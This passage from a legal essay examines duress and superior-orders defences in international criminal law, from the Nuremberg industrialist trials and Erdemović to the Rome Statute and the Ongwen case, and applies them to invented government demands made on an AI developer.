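Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, agreed that there was no special rule for killing. But he thought this meant that the general rule applied, and the general rule allowed duress as a defence on four conditions:

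- the accused faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb;
- he had no adequate way to avoid it;
- his crime was not disproportionate to the threat;
- he had not brought the situation on himself.

Cassese had also read the original records of the British trials that the prosecution relied on. In one, the judge advocate had left the question open. In another, none of the accused had pleaded duress, so the remark rejecting it had no bearing on the outcome. Only one case, from Canada, clearly supported the prosecution, and Cassese cited many Italian and German decisions against it.

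In 1948 a court acquitted Masetti, an Italian officer who had commanded a squad that shot two partisans, partly because the two men would have died even if he and his squad had sacrificed their own lives. Cassese thought that killing to save oneself would seldom be proportionate, but might be when the victims were certain to die anyway. McDonald and Vohrah rejected this exception because they did not want judges to weigh one life against another. They also pointed out that a reasonable person might kill to save his own child even when the victims could have lived.

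Cassese's exception resembles the argument that the Flick directors could not have helped the workers by refusing them, because the state would have sent them elsewhere. But under the exception, the futility of refusing matters only if there was also a threat to life or limb. A director who complied to save his company could not use it, even if he was sure that a competitor would take his place.

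Cassese has the stronger legal argument. It is hard to justify creating a rule for policy reasons and applying it to a defendant who has already acted, and even a light sentence implies that he should have chosen to die. The majority could fairly reply that the "general rule" was not very general if half the world's legal traditions excluded murder from it.

### Duress in the Rome Statute

The states that drafted the Rome Statute in 1998 sided with Cassese on killing. Article 31(1)(d) allows duress as a complete defence to any crime the International Criminal Court can try. It requires all of the following:

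1. There was a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm.
2. The threat was to the accused or to another person.
3. It came from other people, or from circumstances beyond his control.
4. It caused him to commit the crime.
5. He acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid it.
6. He did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he was trying to avoid.

The threat of losing a plant, a contract or a post does not meet the first element, however large the company or certain the loss, because none of these is death or bodily harm. The Krupp judges thought the defendants would have lost only property and jobs by refusing, so they would have reached the same result under this article. The threat of ordinary imprisonment probably does not meet the element either, but the threat of a prison where guards starve or beat people would.

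The Flick directors said they had feared concentration camps and execution. Those threats are serious enough to excuse, but the directors would have difficulty showing that they were "imminent". The International Criminal Court considered that requirement in 2021, in the trial of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that had abducted him as a child. The judges held that an abstract danger is not enough, even if it is continuously present, and neither is a higher probability that something dangerous will happen. They rejected his plea of duress, and he lost his appeal the following year. The 2021 ruling comes close to directly rejecting the Flick judges' view that the Nazi state was always "present" and ready to punish.

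The fourth element matches the Krupp judges' requirement that the threat made the accused do what he otherwise would not have done. A director who wanted the workers anyway could not meet it. The fifth would require a court to consider the options that the Farben majority did not address, such as delaying or resigning.

The last element is a little more lenient than *Wharton*, because it depends on the harm the accused intended and not just the harm he did. A director could argue that he expected the same people to suffer just as much at another plant, so he did not intend to add to the harm. The argument would be much harder to believe if his own managers had mistreated them.

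Some national laws excuse acts done under threats other than death or injury. According to the ICTY's survey, the German code also covered threats to liberty, and the codes of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Japan covered threats to property. A businessman whose property was threatened might therefore have a defence under Japanese law that he would not have in The Hague. But the Japanese code excused him only if he did no more harm than he avoided, and Norwegian and Swedish courts also had to weigh the harm done against the harm avoided. Saving a factory seems unlikely to justify enslaving people under these tests.

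A weaker threat can still reduce a sentence. The International Criminal Court's rules list duress that falls short of a full defence as a mitigating circumstance. The American federal sentencing guidelines of 1987 let judges consider serious coercion, including threats of substantial damage to property, but excluded economic pressure on a business.

### Government orders

Article 33 of the Rome Statute deals with a person who obeyed an order but did not face a threat that would qualify as duress. It covers orders from a government or from a superior, whether military or civilian. The order excuses him only if he meets three conditions together:

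- he had a legal obligation to obey;
- he did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

The article treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. The defence is therefore available only for the other crimes the court can try, in practice mainly war crimes. This is more lenient than Control Council Law No. 10, under which an order could at most reduce a sentence.

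The Rome Statute's defence of superior orders would not have helped the industrialists much. It does not cover crimes against humanity, which include enslavement and deportation when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, as they did under the Nazi programme. A manager accused only of the war crime of making prisoners do forbidden work would have a better chance, but he would have to show that he had not known it was illegal. The defence also requires a legal duty to obey, which excludes much ordinary government pressure. A minister's request or a tempting contract creates no such duty, even if the company is eager to please the government.

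A defendant whose plea of superior orders fails under Article 33 can still plead duress under Article 31. Someone who faced a genuine threat to his life therefore does not lose that defence because he was following an order. This settles, for the statute's own court, the question that divided Hebert from his colleagues on the Farben bench.

### The industrialist rulings as law

Hebert's view had more support at the time than the Rome Statute might suggest. He wanted threats and necessity to affect only the sentence in the Farben case, and the ICTY notes that Poland and Norway passed laws on war criminals with the same rule in December 1946.

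German courts that applied Law No. 10 in the late 1940s took the opposite view. Cassese describes a case in Aachen in which a Gestapo chief, pistol in hand, had ordered two border policemen to shoot an undertaker called Salvini in September 1944. One of the policemen stood trial after the war. In January 1949 the court concluded that Law No. 10 ruled out superior orders as a defence but not necessity, and acquitted him. The court's reasoning on this point is better than that in either Flick or Farben, and the threat was far more definite than any the directors had described.

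Heller criticises the industrialists' acquittals mainly on the facts. He thinks Hebert was wrong to exclude the plea altogether, but doubts that the directors faced anything like the danger they claimed. Later studies of firms that turned down camp prisoners support his doubts.

Cassese offers the best defence of the Flick and Farben rulings. He cites them as well-known cases in which courts upheld duress for offences other than killing, and he thinks the Krupp tribunal reached the opposite result only because its facts were different. The Erdemović majority limited its decision to soldiers who kill, so Flick and Farben can still be cited as authority for the idea that a businessman can plead coercion.

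The Flick and Farben judgments are much weaker authority on what a defendant must prove. The judges excused men who had never refused an order to find out whether the danger was real. Cassese thought that someone who received a plainly illegal order had to refuse it first, and could plead duress only if he then gave way to a threat to life or limb. Erdemović said he had done this, but few of the acquitted directors could have said the same. Still, the condition seems too strict for someone who has just watched the authorities kill another person for refusing.

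It is also unclear how far the tribunals were stating international law. McDonald and Vohrah thought that when Law No. 10 was silent, the post-war judges borrowed from their own countries' law. The Flick and Krupp judges did rely on *Wharton*, an American textbook. Their reasoning may still be right, but a modern court has no particular duty to follow it, especially where the Rome Statute provides its own test.

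### A company and its managers

The law of duress protects people. A government's threat to close a company, seize its property or ruin its business, sometimes called corporate death, therefore does not by itself excuse the company's managers. Each manager must show that he or another person was threatened with death or injury. A chief executive could rely on a threat to injure an employee, because Article 31 covers threats to others, but not on the shareholders' losses.

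Contract law is more favourable to companies. In some countries, a firm that signs a contract under illegitimate economic pressure can ask a court to set it aside. This protects the firm against the party that applied the pressure, but does not cancel its liability to people it has harmed in the meantime.

Norbert Wollheim's suit against IG Farben tested what a company owed such people. The Nazis deported Wollheim, a Jewish man from Berlin, to Auschwitz in March 1943 and murdered his wife and small son there. He survived nearly two years of forced labour at Farben's site. In 1951 he sued the company, then in liquidation, for 10,000 marks.

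Farben's lawyers argued that the state had controlled the use of prisoners and that the SS was responsible for how they lived. In June 1953 a Frankfurt court awarded Wollheim the full amount. The judges held that the company had a duty to protect the life and health of the people who worked for it, even though the SS supplied and guarded the prisoners, and that it had been at least negligent. They took the managers' claim that they had not known about conditions as a sign of how little the managers cared.

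The court avoided much of the difficulty of the criminal cases. Wollheim was seeking compensation from the firm that had used him, so the court did not have to decide what a particular director had feared or whether he deserved prison. It also separated employing prisoners from mistreating them, which the Krupp judges had failed to do when they weighed the harm. But the case came from Auschwitz, where even the lenient Farben majority had found that the firm acted on its own initiative, so we cannot tell from it how a German court would have treated a plant that had reluctantly accepted workers and looked after them as well as it could.

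Farben appealed but settled in 1957, agreeing to pay 30 million marks to former prisoners without admitting liability, so no higher court ruled on the company's defence.

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies non-binding guidance for this situation. Under Principle 23, a company should obey local law and respect human rights. Where the two conflict, it should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. According to the official commentary, if local conditions make full respect impossible, the company should go as far as it can and be able to show what it did. Under Principle 23, it should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, even where prosecution is unlikely.

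Under the principles, state pressure therefore changes what a company should do but does not end its responsibility. A firm that has protested, narrowed the order and kept records is in a better position than one that says it had no choice. According to the commentary on Principle 19, a company may depend too heavily on a harmful relationship to leave it. If it stays, it should keep trying to reduce the harm and accept the consequences for its reputation, finances and legal position.

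## Four demands on an AI developer, judged by each test

The four demands in this section are invented. They all concern one imaginary AI developer, which sells a general-purpose model to its own government. Suppose that a prosecutor later charges the firm's chief executive, that a court with jurisdiction hears the case, and that he pleads coercion. The demands are:

- A supply-planning order. The government lawfully orders the firm to give it priority access to the model, which the army will use to plan deliveries of food, fuel and spare parts.
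- A surveillance demand. Officials threaten to end the firm's contracts unless it lifts its ban on bulk surveillance of the country's residents.
- A selection order. A secret order, backed by prison, requires the firm to build a system that picks out members of a minority for unlawful detention.
- A larger offer. After receiving the selection order, the firm offers the government a bigger system than it asked for, in the hope of winning computing capacity.

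In each case the court would ask, in this order, whether there was a crime to excuse, what the executive knew, what threat he faced, what else he could have done, who took the initiative, and whether he prevented more harm than he caused.

### Planning military supplies

The executive doesn't need a plea of coercion here, because planning an army's deliveries is not a crime. The Farben and Krupp tribunals acquitted men whose firms had supplied far more than logistics. Judge Anderson warned in *United States v Krupp* that if helping a war effort were criminal, every citizen would have to decide "in advance and at his peril" whether his country's war was lawful.

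Because the executive commits no crime by obeying a priority order, he needs no excuse, and most of the other questions matter little. The penalty for disobeying may be too mild to excuse anything, and he could perhaps have gone to court, but neither point counts against him. Nor would it matter if he had lobbied for the order himself, because under the Farben rule initiative only takes away an excuse.

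Knowledge could change this result. A model that schedules fuel trains can also be used to schedule deportation trains. If the executive had good evidence that the army was using it for deportations and kept supplying access, he would be knowingly helping with a crime. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025), the court's prosecutors may contact a company or its officers directly to notify them that their technology is involved in crimes. An executive who had received such a notice would find it hard to claim he didn't know.

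### Lifting a ban on surveillance

Bulk surveillance is not on the Rome Statute's list of crimes either, though it may well break national law. In the real dispute with Anthropic, Fox News reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), filed a brief with the D.C. Circuit on how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. Both sides could be right, because an official can sincerely reject "mass surveillance" and still want to run a model over millions of records that his agency already holds.

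Now suppose the surveillance does serve an international crime, because the security service uses the results to find dissidents and torture them. The executive would have no excuse under any of the four tests. The officials threatened only the firm's business. Under the Farben rule, an order excuses a person only if it takes away his moral choice, and a customer's threat to leave does not do that. The Krupp judges would not have excused the executive even if he had stood to lose the whole company. The states that drafted the Rome Statute considered counting threats to property as duress and decided against it. Under Hebert's rule, the pressure could at most shorten the sentence, and a lost contract would probably not shorten it much.

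The executive also had an obvious alternative, to keep the ban and lose the contracts. Amodei's offer to help the Defense Department move to another vendor shows that a firm can do this without leaving its customer stranded.

A claim of ignorance would also be hard to believe. An executive who signs a general "any lawful use" clause may never think about surveillance, but this one negotiated over that use specifically, so he can't say the possibility never occurred to him. A prosecutor would ask what he thought the officials wanted it for. The negotiation does not prove, however, that he knew about the torture.

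Officials could make the threat much worse without changing the result. If they told every military contractor to stop dealing with the firm, as Hegseth did with Anthropic, the pressure would be more unfair and might ruin the firm, but it would still not threaten anybody's life or health.

### Choosing people for detention

The selection order is the hardest of the four. Assume the government has already locked up thousands of members of the minority without charge, and the executive knows this. Imprisonment and persecution are crimes against humanity when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, even if software chooses the victims. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, describes international criminal law as technology-neutral, so a crime is a crime "whether committed using a gun or a computer".

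The nearest real dispute is the Falun Gong lawsuit against Cisco. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco developed customised software at its California offices, according to CFR's *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. Cisco denies customising products to help with repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*. The Supreme Court ended the suit without deciding who was right.

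Customisation matters because engineers who adapt a product to a task have to learn what the task is. In the invented case, the order describes the task, so nobody could seriously dispute what the executive knew. He would also struggle to deny having the purpose the Rome Statute requires, since the system has only one function and he approved it. He could not blame the company either, because the Krupp judges held an officer liable for a crime in the firm's business if he committed it himself or if others did so at his direction or with his permission.

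Prosecutors might prefer to charge him with contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose, which would not require him to share the group's aim. The ICC's prosecutors suggested in a draft policy that this charge suited people who help with digital crimes. Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out* objects that they did not explain why. The objection is reasonable for digital crimes in general, but the charge fits this executive well because the order sets out the government's plan.

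The executive has his best chance under the Farben rule. He did not ask for the order and did no more than it required. The Farben majority excused plant managers because of a general climate of terror, and a specific threat of prison is more definite. His defence is weaker if he could have stalled, challenged the order or resigned. The majority paid little attention to such options, so it would probably have acquitted him. A modern court that applied the same rule carefully might well convict him.

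Under the Krupp test, the developer would first have to show that he honestly feared prison and would not have built the system otherwise. Even if he could, he would probably lose on proportion, because the Krupp judges thought that even a concentration camp would have left the defendants no worse off than the people they had used as forced labour. A few years in an ordinary prison is a much smaller harm than that, and the court would have to weigh it against thousands of unlawful detentions.

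He could answer, as the German directors did, that his refusal would not have saved anyone. The strength of this answer depends on who else could have built the system. If a steelworks refused workers, the labour office could send them to dozens of other plants, but perhaps only two or three firms in a country can build a system like this one. If those firms all refused, the police would have to choose people by slower methods, and some of those people might have time to leave.

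Hebert would have convicted him and taken the threat into account in the sentence.

Under the Rome Statute, the threat of an ordinary prison is probably not enough for duress. The threat of a prison where guards beat inmates might be, but the harm must also be imminent. In the case of Dominic Ongwen, the Ugandan rebel commander, the appeal judges confirmed that duress is not available unless the threatened harm would happen "sufficiently soon". *The Defence of Duress* (Lubaale, 2025) explains that they also told courts to judge the threat objectively. An executive who honestly but wrongly believed that the police would torture him could therefore satisfy the Krupp judges on that point but fail at the International Criminal Court.

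Judge Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua disagreed in a 2024 case there about the armed groups that occupied Timbuktu, in Mali. He thought that duress did apply to the accused, and he criticised the reading in Ongwen as too narrow. Lubaale also doubts that the harm should have to be so close, since courts have other ways to prevent abuse of the defence. The executive could cite both, but one judge's separate opinion is weak support against an appeal ruling.

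The answer could be different for one of the firm's engineers. If armed police stood over her while she wrote the code and threatened to break her hands, she would face an imminent injury and have no means of escape. She would still have to show that she did not intend a greater harm than the one she was avoiding, which is difficult when the system will put thousands of people in prison. But her plea would be much stronger than her employer's, and a court should not reject it because his fails.

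### Offering more than the order required

Suppose the order covered one province, but the executive offered to extend the system to the whole country in return for space for the firm in a state-owned data centre. He would then have no defence under any of the tests.

The executive's offer resembles the freight-car case, except that it concerns people rather than railway wagons. It also resembles the case of the steel industrialist Hermann Röchling. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, he asked Berlin for a census of young people in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, so that the authorities could force them into war plants or the army. He also wanted a law to make the work compulsory. The Farben majority wrote that Röchling, Weiss and Flick had "embraced the opportunity" to exploit the forced labour programme, and had done a good deal to broaden it. The executive has done the same,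 because the people detained in the other provinces would have stayed free without his offer.

The Krupp judges would say that the developer's will coincided with the government's. He would fail the Rome Statute's test because the threat did not cause him to make the offer. Hebert would find hardly anything to mitigate the sentence. He thought Farben's expectation of "the support of, and rewards from, the regime" tended to refute its claim of coercion (Nuernberg Military Tribunal), and computing capacity is a reward of that kind.

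The offer might also destroy the plea for the original, smaller system, but this is less clear. Read literally, the Farben rule might have that effect, since the executive did more than the order required. It seems fairer to judge each act separately, as the Flick judges did when they treated the freight cars as an exception to a plea of necessity that they otherwise accepted. The offer would still be damaging evidence about the earlier work, because an executive who says he built the first system only out of fear has to explain why he then tried to sell a second one. The judges in Ongwen's trial drew a similar inference when they counted his loyalty and his promotions against him.

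If the state controlled nearly all the country's computing capacity, the executive might say that his firm would have collapsed without the deal. That would make his motive easier to understand, but he would still have acted out of fear of losing a business.

### The results under each test

The entries for the surveillance demand assume that the surveillance served an international crime. If it did not, the executive has no international crime to excuse.

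| Demand | IG Farben rule | Krupp test | Hebert's rule | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-planning order | No crime to excuse | No crime to excuse | No crime to excuse | No crime to excuse |
| Surveillance demand | Plea fails; he could have declined | Plea fails; only business was at risk | Guilty; little or no reduction in sentence | Plea fails; no threat of death or injury |
| Selection order | Plea probably succeeds | Plea probably fails on proportion | Guilty, with a shorter sentence | Plea fails for ordinary prison; doubtful for a violent one |
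| Larger offer | Plea fails; he took the initiative | Plea fails; he wanted the work | Guilty; almost no reduction in sentence | Plea fails; the threat did not cause the offer |

The choice of test affects the verdict only for the selection order. As far as the public record shows, no government has made a demand like that of an American AI developer. For demands closer to the ones in the news, a developer's lawyers would gain very little from arguing about whether Flick or Krupp was right.

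### Where the comparison with German industry holds

AI developers under government pressure are in some ways in the same position as the German industrial firms. In both cases, a government wants something that only a few firms can make, and each firm knows a competitor may supply it. The German state rationed steel and labour, and a modern government could ration computing capacity, export licences or permission to release a model. In both cases, the firm's own experts also advise the government on what to ask for.

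The German directors used forced workers in their own plants, while an AI developer supplies a tool that somebody else uses. On the question of guilt, an AI executive is therefore closer to Bruno Tesch, who sold poison gas to the SS, than to Flick. The difference also matters for the coercion defence. A plant manager who could not refuse forced workers could still feed them properly and let them into the air-raid shelter, but a developer has far fewer chances to reduce the harm from what it has agreed to, particularly once the system is running on a police network.

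Another difference is that courts can review many government demands today. They don't always help, as Anthropic found in the D.C. Circuit. But an executive who had a realistic chance of stopping an order in court and never tried can't easily say he had no choice.

Under the Farben rule, the outcome for the selection order could depend on whether the executive could have challenged it in court. If a judge could have suspended the order within days, the plea should fail. If the executive went to a secret court and lost, and the fines or arrests were about to start, the plea becomes much stronger. In the surveillance case, the plea would fail even if the courts were closed, because he could still have turned down the contracts.

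Most of what governments want from AI developers is also not an international crime, whereas the Nazi labour programme plainly was. Of the four demands, the supply-planning order would be judged most differently if it were criminal. Once the executive knows that he is helping to schedule deportations, he needs an excuse, and the penalty for refusing is at most a short prison term. He would then be in much the same position as under the selection order, but facing a weaker threat.

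AI firms have so far faced commercial loss much more than violence. But if officials in the surveillance case threatened to kill the executive's daughter that night, he would have a good plea under the Farben rule. He might also have one under the Krupp test and the Rome Statute, depending on how much harm he expected the surveillance to do. Hebert would still convict him, which is the best argument against Hebert's rule. If officials had dictated the terms of the larger offer, it would be an offer only in name, and the same threat could excuse it too.

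### Weights that nobody can recall

Two features of AI make the developer's position worse than the German comparison suggests. First, a government can keep and reuse what it receives. Flick could not recall a delivered freight car either, but a freight car carries one load at a time and eventually wears out. A government with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on as many machines as it owns, for purposes nobody mentioned when it asked for the weights.

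Much of this applies even when the firm supplies a finished model and does not intend to give up control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a Claude model on the Defense Department's systems stays unchanged until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. The government version includes a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything. A developer in that position can withhold the next version but has no control over the one already installed.

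If the supply-planning order required the model's weights instead of access, the executive would still commit no crime by obeying an honest order. But he could no longer cut off the army's access if it later turned to deportations, so he would have more reason to ask about its plans beforehand. If he already had good evidence that the army planned deportations, handing over the weights could make him an accomplice.

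If an executive facing the selection order handed over the weights and let the police build the system themselves, his position could well be worse under any test that weighs harm than if his company built it, because the police could use the model against other groups too. He might think this was a milder form of compliance, and it would spare his engineers the worst of the work.

### A state that depends on the firm

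A developer may also have helped to create the state's dependence on it, as Anthropic did with its early work on classified systems. In April 2026, weeks after the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, news reports cited by the California court said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the company's Mythos model.

Thayer's objection to a supplier's veto covers only lawful operations, so the government's dependence on the firm doesn't oblige the executive to build the selection system. But that dependence does affect the plea of coercion, because a government that can't replace a supplier has a stronger motive to threaten it and also more to lose by carrying out the threat. The executive may therefore have had more bargaining power than he admits. The Krupp judges made a similar point about the firm's influential friends, though that kind of protection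 can fail, as it did for the steel companies.

Dependence could also defeat the plea under the Farben rule, which excludes anyone who was responsible for the order. Selling a general-purpose model to the army would not make the executive responsible for the selection order. But he would be responsible if his sales staff had shown the police how accurately the model could guess a person's ethnicity from names and phone records, because the order would then be partly the firm's own idea. The most promising entry in the table would change from "probably succeeds" to "fails".

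### Records that would show real resistance

An executive who resisted will need to prove it, perhaps years later and to judges who have heard others claim it falsely. The most useful documents are those written at the time, before anyone expected a trial. Krupp's correspondence about forced workers badly damaged its directors' case. In the Anthropic case, Michael's email saying that a deal was "very close" undermined the government's claim that the company was a serious threat.

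The executive's file should contain at least these things:

- the demand itself, and earlier messages and sales presentations that show who first suggested it;
- a written objection that gives reasons, sent before the firm complied;
- an account of each threat, including who made it, when, and who else was in the room;
- evidence of what the firm tried instead, such as a court challenge, a narrower system or an offer to help the government find another supplier;
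- a comparison of what the order required with what the engineers built;
- details of any payment, contract or computing capacity that the firm received afterwards.

Anthropic had much of this evidence. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months, and in January Amodei explained the proposed restrictions in detail. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, attended the meeting where Hegseth made his threats, and the government did not dispute her description of it. Anthropic was defending a refusal rather than excusing a crime, but an executive who gave in would want the same kind of evidence.

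Protest alone is not enough. General von Falkenhausen, the German military commander in Belgium, testified that the authorities had introduced compulsory labour there against his "explicit and constant protest", but also that he had thought it more important to keep the local economy running. His objection may have been genuine, but it was partly about efficiency. Hebert gave Farben's managers no credit for such worries. An executive who had complained only that the selection system would be expensive or inaccurate would not have shown he was unwilling to build it.

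Showing that he had made the system a little less harmful would not help the executive much either. Hebert thought that efforts to improve the workers' conditions could reduce a sentence but not excuse taking part (Nuernberg Military Tribunal). Under the other tests such efforts are better evidence, especially if the executive took a risk to make them. But they can also count against him, as the Krupp managers' defiance of the Gestapo did, so he should be ready to explain why he could resist on one point and not on another.

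A secret order makes all of this harder, because keeping or sharing the documents may be an offence. The safest course is probably to file the objection with a court or official allowed to see the order, so that a copy exists outside the firm. Even a complete file might be self-serving, since an executive who expects a trial can write protests for future judges to read while his staff work enthusiastically on the system. Judges should therefore give more weight to steps that harmed his own interests, such as turning down the computing capacity or resigning. If he resigned, they would still have to ask what he had approved before he left.
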